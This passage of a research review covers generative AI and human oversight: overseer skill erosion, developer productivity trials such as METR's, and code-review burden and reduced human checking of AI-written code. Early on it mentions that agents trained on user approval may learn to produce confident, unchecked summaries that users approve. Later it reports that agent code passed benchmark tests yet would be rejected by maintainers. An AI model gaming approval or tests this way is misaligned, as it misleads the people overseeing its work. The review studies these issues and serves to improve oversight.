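They also suggest monitoring the overseers, for instance by planting known errors in an agent's work to see who catches them. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measures. Bainbridge objected to artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting the computer. This objection is weaker if overseers know that some errors are planted and are later told which ones.

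Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people work with these systems, the less able they are to supervise them. Tired approvals could also make the agents worse. If developers train an agent on what users approve, it may learn to produce confident summaries that users approve without much checking. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. That is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it isn't evidence that skill erodes. The research they cite on erosion mostly concerns people who used AI to write, study or make decisions, rather than people who had supervised agents for months.

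### Is practice missing from the list?

The clearest experiment on AI and programming skill is about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

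The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The gap is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished. The largest gap in scores was on debugging. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about it because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

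Results varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug and verify | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
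| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with. Still, the pattern fits Bainbridge's suspicion that people learn little from what they don't have to think about. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because they require even less of the user. But the experiment lasted about an hour and tested how people acquire a new skill, so it can't show whether people lose skills they already have.

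Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help performed worse once they had to work without it, though again they had chosen for themselves whether to ask. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached contests that ban AI. The results were consistent with people gaining skill when they use AI alongside practice and doing worse when they use it as a replacement. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments often find that people's unaided ability stays flat or falls after they use AI, but nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning at scale.

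Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was practice, either through a short spell of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. "Ironies of Generative AI" (2024) doesn't include practice among its five remedies. This is a serious gap if people are to keep checking AI's work for years, though the omission makes sense in a paper about productivity and tool design, since practice takes time and employers usually have to arrange it. Mitchell and colleagues fill the gap by asking that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

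Practicing without AI may reduce output only modestly. Suppose AI makes someone 17% more productive, the average that Coupé and Wu estimated, and they spend a tenth of their working time practicing on real tasks without it. They would still produce about 15% more than if they never used AI. The reduction is larger when AI helps more. If AI doubled their output, the same practice would bring the increase down from 100% to 90%.

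It is less clear what they should practise. Shen and Tamkin expect debugging, reading code and understanding concepts to matter more for supervising AI, and remembering the exact form of commands to matter less. The developers in their experiment who were best at debugging had written code themselves and fixed their own mistakes, so drills in finding faults in AI-written code may not be enough.

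## Whether users lose time: trials and company data from code suggestions to AI agents

Generative AI could slow down the person using it, save that person time but leave their colleagues more to check, or lead people to check less carefully, so that mistakes have to be dealt with later. Simkute and colleagues mostly argue that it can slow down the user. Since then, researchers have measured all three effects in real workplaces, with far more people than the early Copilot studies had.

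### Code suggestions at three companies

In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen developers before others. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The researchers treated each pull request, a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review, as a unit of finished work.

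The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Developers often went a week without completing a pull request, and many ignored the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot had signed up after two weeks. Of the three results, only Microsoft's was statistically significant by itself. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

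Copilot's effect on code quality differed between companies. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code from Copilot users. At Accenture, developers with Copilot compiled their code (turned it into a runnable program) almost twice as often, but it compiled successfully less often. Cui and colleagues suggest that these developers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling them to see whether they worked. That would be a shift from producing code to checking it, though across the three companies Copilot users still finished more work.

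Counting pull requests has two weaknesses. Developers can raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, although Cui and colleagues expect each company's conventions to keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. The count also leaves out the time that coworkers spend on reviews.

### A slowdown among experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured time instead, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Working at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, they recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

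Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%.

To find out how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings by activity, at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for the AI, and some writing prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

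The shift from production to evaluation did occur, then, but reviewing seems to take too little time to explain the whole slowdown. At these rates, a task that took 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. Without the reviewing and cleanup, it would still take about 108. This calculation is rough because the recordings cover only some of the tasks. It may also understate the time spent checking, since the researchers labeled testing and debugging separately.

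Developers lost some of the time on output they threw away. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's attempts, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code by hand. They showed little sign of complacency. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had to modify it. The AI's unreliability seems to have slowed these developers more than it lowered the quality of their code.

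The trial fits task-complexity polarization less well. Developers lost more time on the kinds of tasks they knew best, and found AI more helpful with unfamiliar ones. One estimated that AI had saved three hours on a feature they had never used before. Experts already do familiar work quickly, which leaves little time for AI to save. The trial also provides little evidence about interruptions, because developers asked for help through a chat or an agent on most tasks.

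Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the projects, the projects' size and complexity, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information that developers knew but had never written down. They call this evidence speculative because the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. They also warn against applying the result to most developers, to other occupations or to later tools. They think AI might well speed up work on small new projects considerably.

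### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were moving to AI agents. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Either group might have saved no time, but both intervals exclude a 19% slowdown.

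METR considers these figures a poor guide to AI's current effect, and probably too low. More developers were refusing to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

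An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer spends by 4% on half of their tasks and by 50% on the other half. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 27%. A developer who submits only tasks from the first group will appear to save 4%.

This explanation calls for some caution. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers had also been badly wrong about AI in the first trial, so their reluctance to give it up doesn't prove that it saves them time. However, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted large savings, compared with 6% overall. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where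 AI helps, and the tasks they held back would probably have raised the average speedup.

Agents also made time harder to record, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long each task had taken.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but they depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much more value they created with AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, though METR gave reasons to doubt a gain that large. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of coding assistants and found that positive results were more common when researchers asked for people's impressions than when they used objective measures or statistical tests.

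Company figures can be much larger. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that each line of code was as good and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his estimate.

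METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In a pilot it described in November 2026, METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. The design compares how much people get done with each model, but it can't show whether they would have done better without AI.

There is good evidence that early-2025 AI tools slowed down expert developers working on projects they knew well. Later agents probably don't slow down most developers, although there is still no reliable estimate of how much time they save.

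### More code for colleagues to check

Developers had noticed their work changing before agents became common. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. The 88 who answered these questions both times reported a shift from designing and writing code towards reviewing, testing and debugging, though no single task changed significantly.

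Vella and Blincoe call directing, evaluating and correcting AI "supervisory engineering work". But on average, their participants said they spent about as long reviewing as they would without AI, and slightly less time testing and debugging. These are impressions from people who mostly used Copilot and ChatGPT, and their estimates don't include the time colleagues spent reviewing the code.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 that made it possible to follow code from one person to the next. The records came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some. Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after it adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that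 had not. This method, staggered difference-in-differences, measures the effect of AI only if the firms would have followed similar trends without it.

Coding assistants had small effects. Agents increased the lines of code developers added by 30%, commits (saved changes to the code) by 20%, and pull requests by 23%. But the firms didn't complete significantly more of the tasks in their project trackers, where a task counts as complete only when its code is in use. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%, and they found no sign that the tasks had grown longer.

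They trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to check, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments. This resembles the extra work that Simkute and colleagues described, except that much of it falls on someone other than the user. The added review used up much of the gain, but the estimated effect on completed tasks was still slightly positive.

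In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more software releases.

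Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's work. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen only for illustration, the model gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

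Suppose all three quantities start at 1. If the amount of code triples and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

The pattern fits a human bottleneck, but Demirer and colleagues infer it from the model. Customers may also be part of the limit. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

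Other kinds of work may not have this bottleneck. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which an AI assistant raised customer support workers' productivity by 14%, and Yao notes that novices and less skilled workers gained most. In a support chat, the worker who reads a suggested reply usually sends it too, so the extra work doesn't pile up for a second reviewer. But the study used an early assistant, so it is weak evidence about agents.

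### Whether people check less carefully

The most detailed evidence on reviewers comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and by the end of the study AI had written about 90% of its pull requests.

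The company reached its target in the tenth month. It is uncertain how much AI contributed, because other factors raised everyone's output at the same time. He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level as they used it more, though some of their other methods give much smaller effects. The gain was 44% in codebases created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. This is consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

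Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to AI for much of the reviewing.

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
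| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review was in reviews with comments. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, while approving twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem more likely to have been short of time than to have become less careful. They also weren't especially lenient towards AI. AI pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval and merging.

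Checking less is complacency only if the code still needs checking, and in early 2026 much of it did. In March, researchers reported in METR's *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written pull requests that passed a standard benchmark's automated tests. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents. In its sessions, only 44% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits, and agent-written code had more security vulnerabilities than human-written code. The same users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns, so many of them were paying attention.

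At the company with the mandate, reduced human review didn't lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught mistakes people no longer looked for. But these measures can miss security holes and code that works today but is hard to maintain later. A 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which Bhati also cites, linked greater use of AI to faster but less stable software delivery, though it can't show that AI was the cause.

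Parasuraman and colleagues could measure complacency in their flight simulator because they knew which malfunctions the automation had missed. The company study by He and colleagues had no such count of errors in the code. It found that people now look at a smaller share of the code, but it could not determine whether they miss a larger share of the errors.
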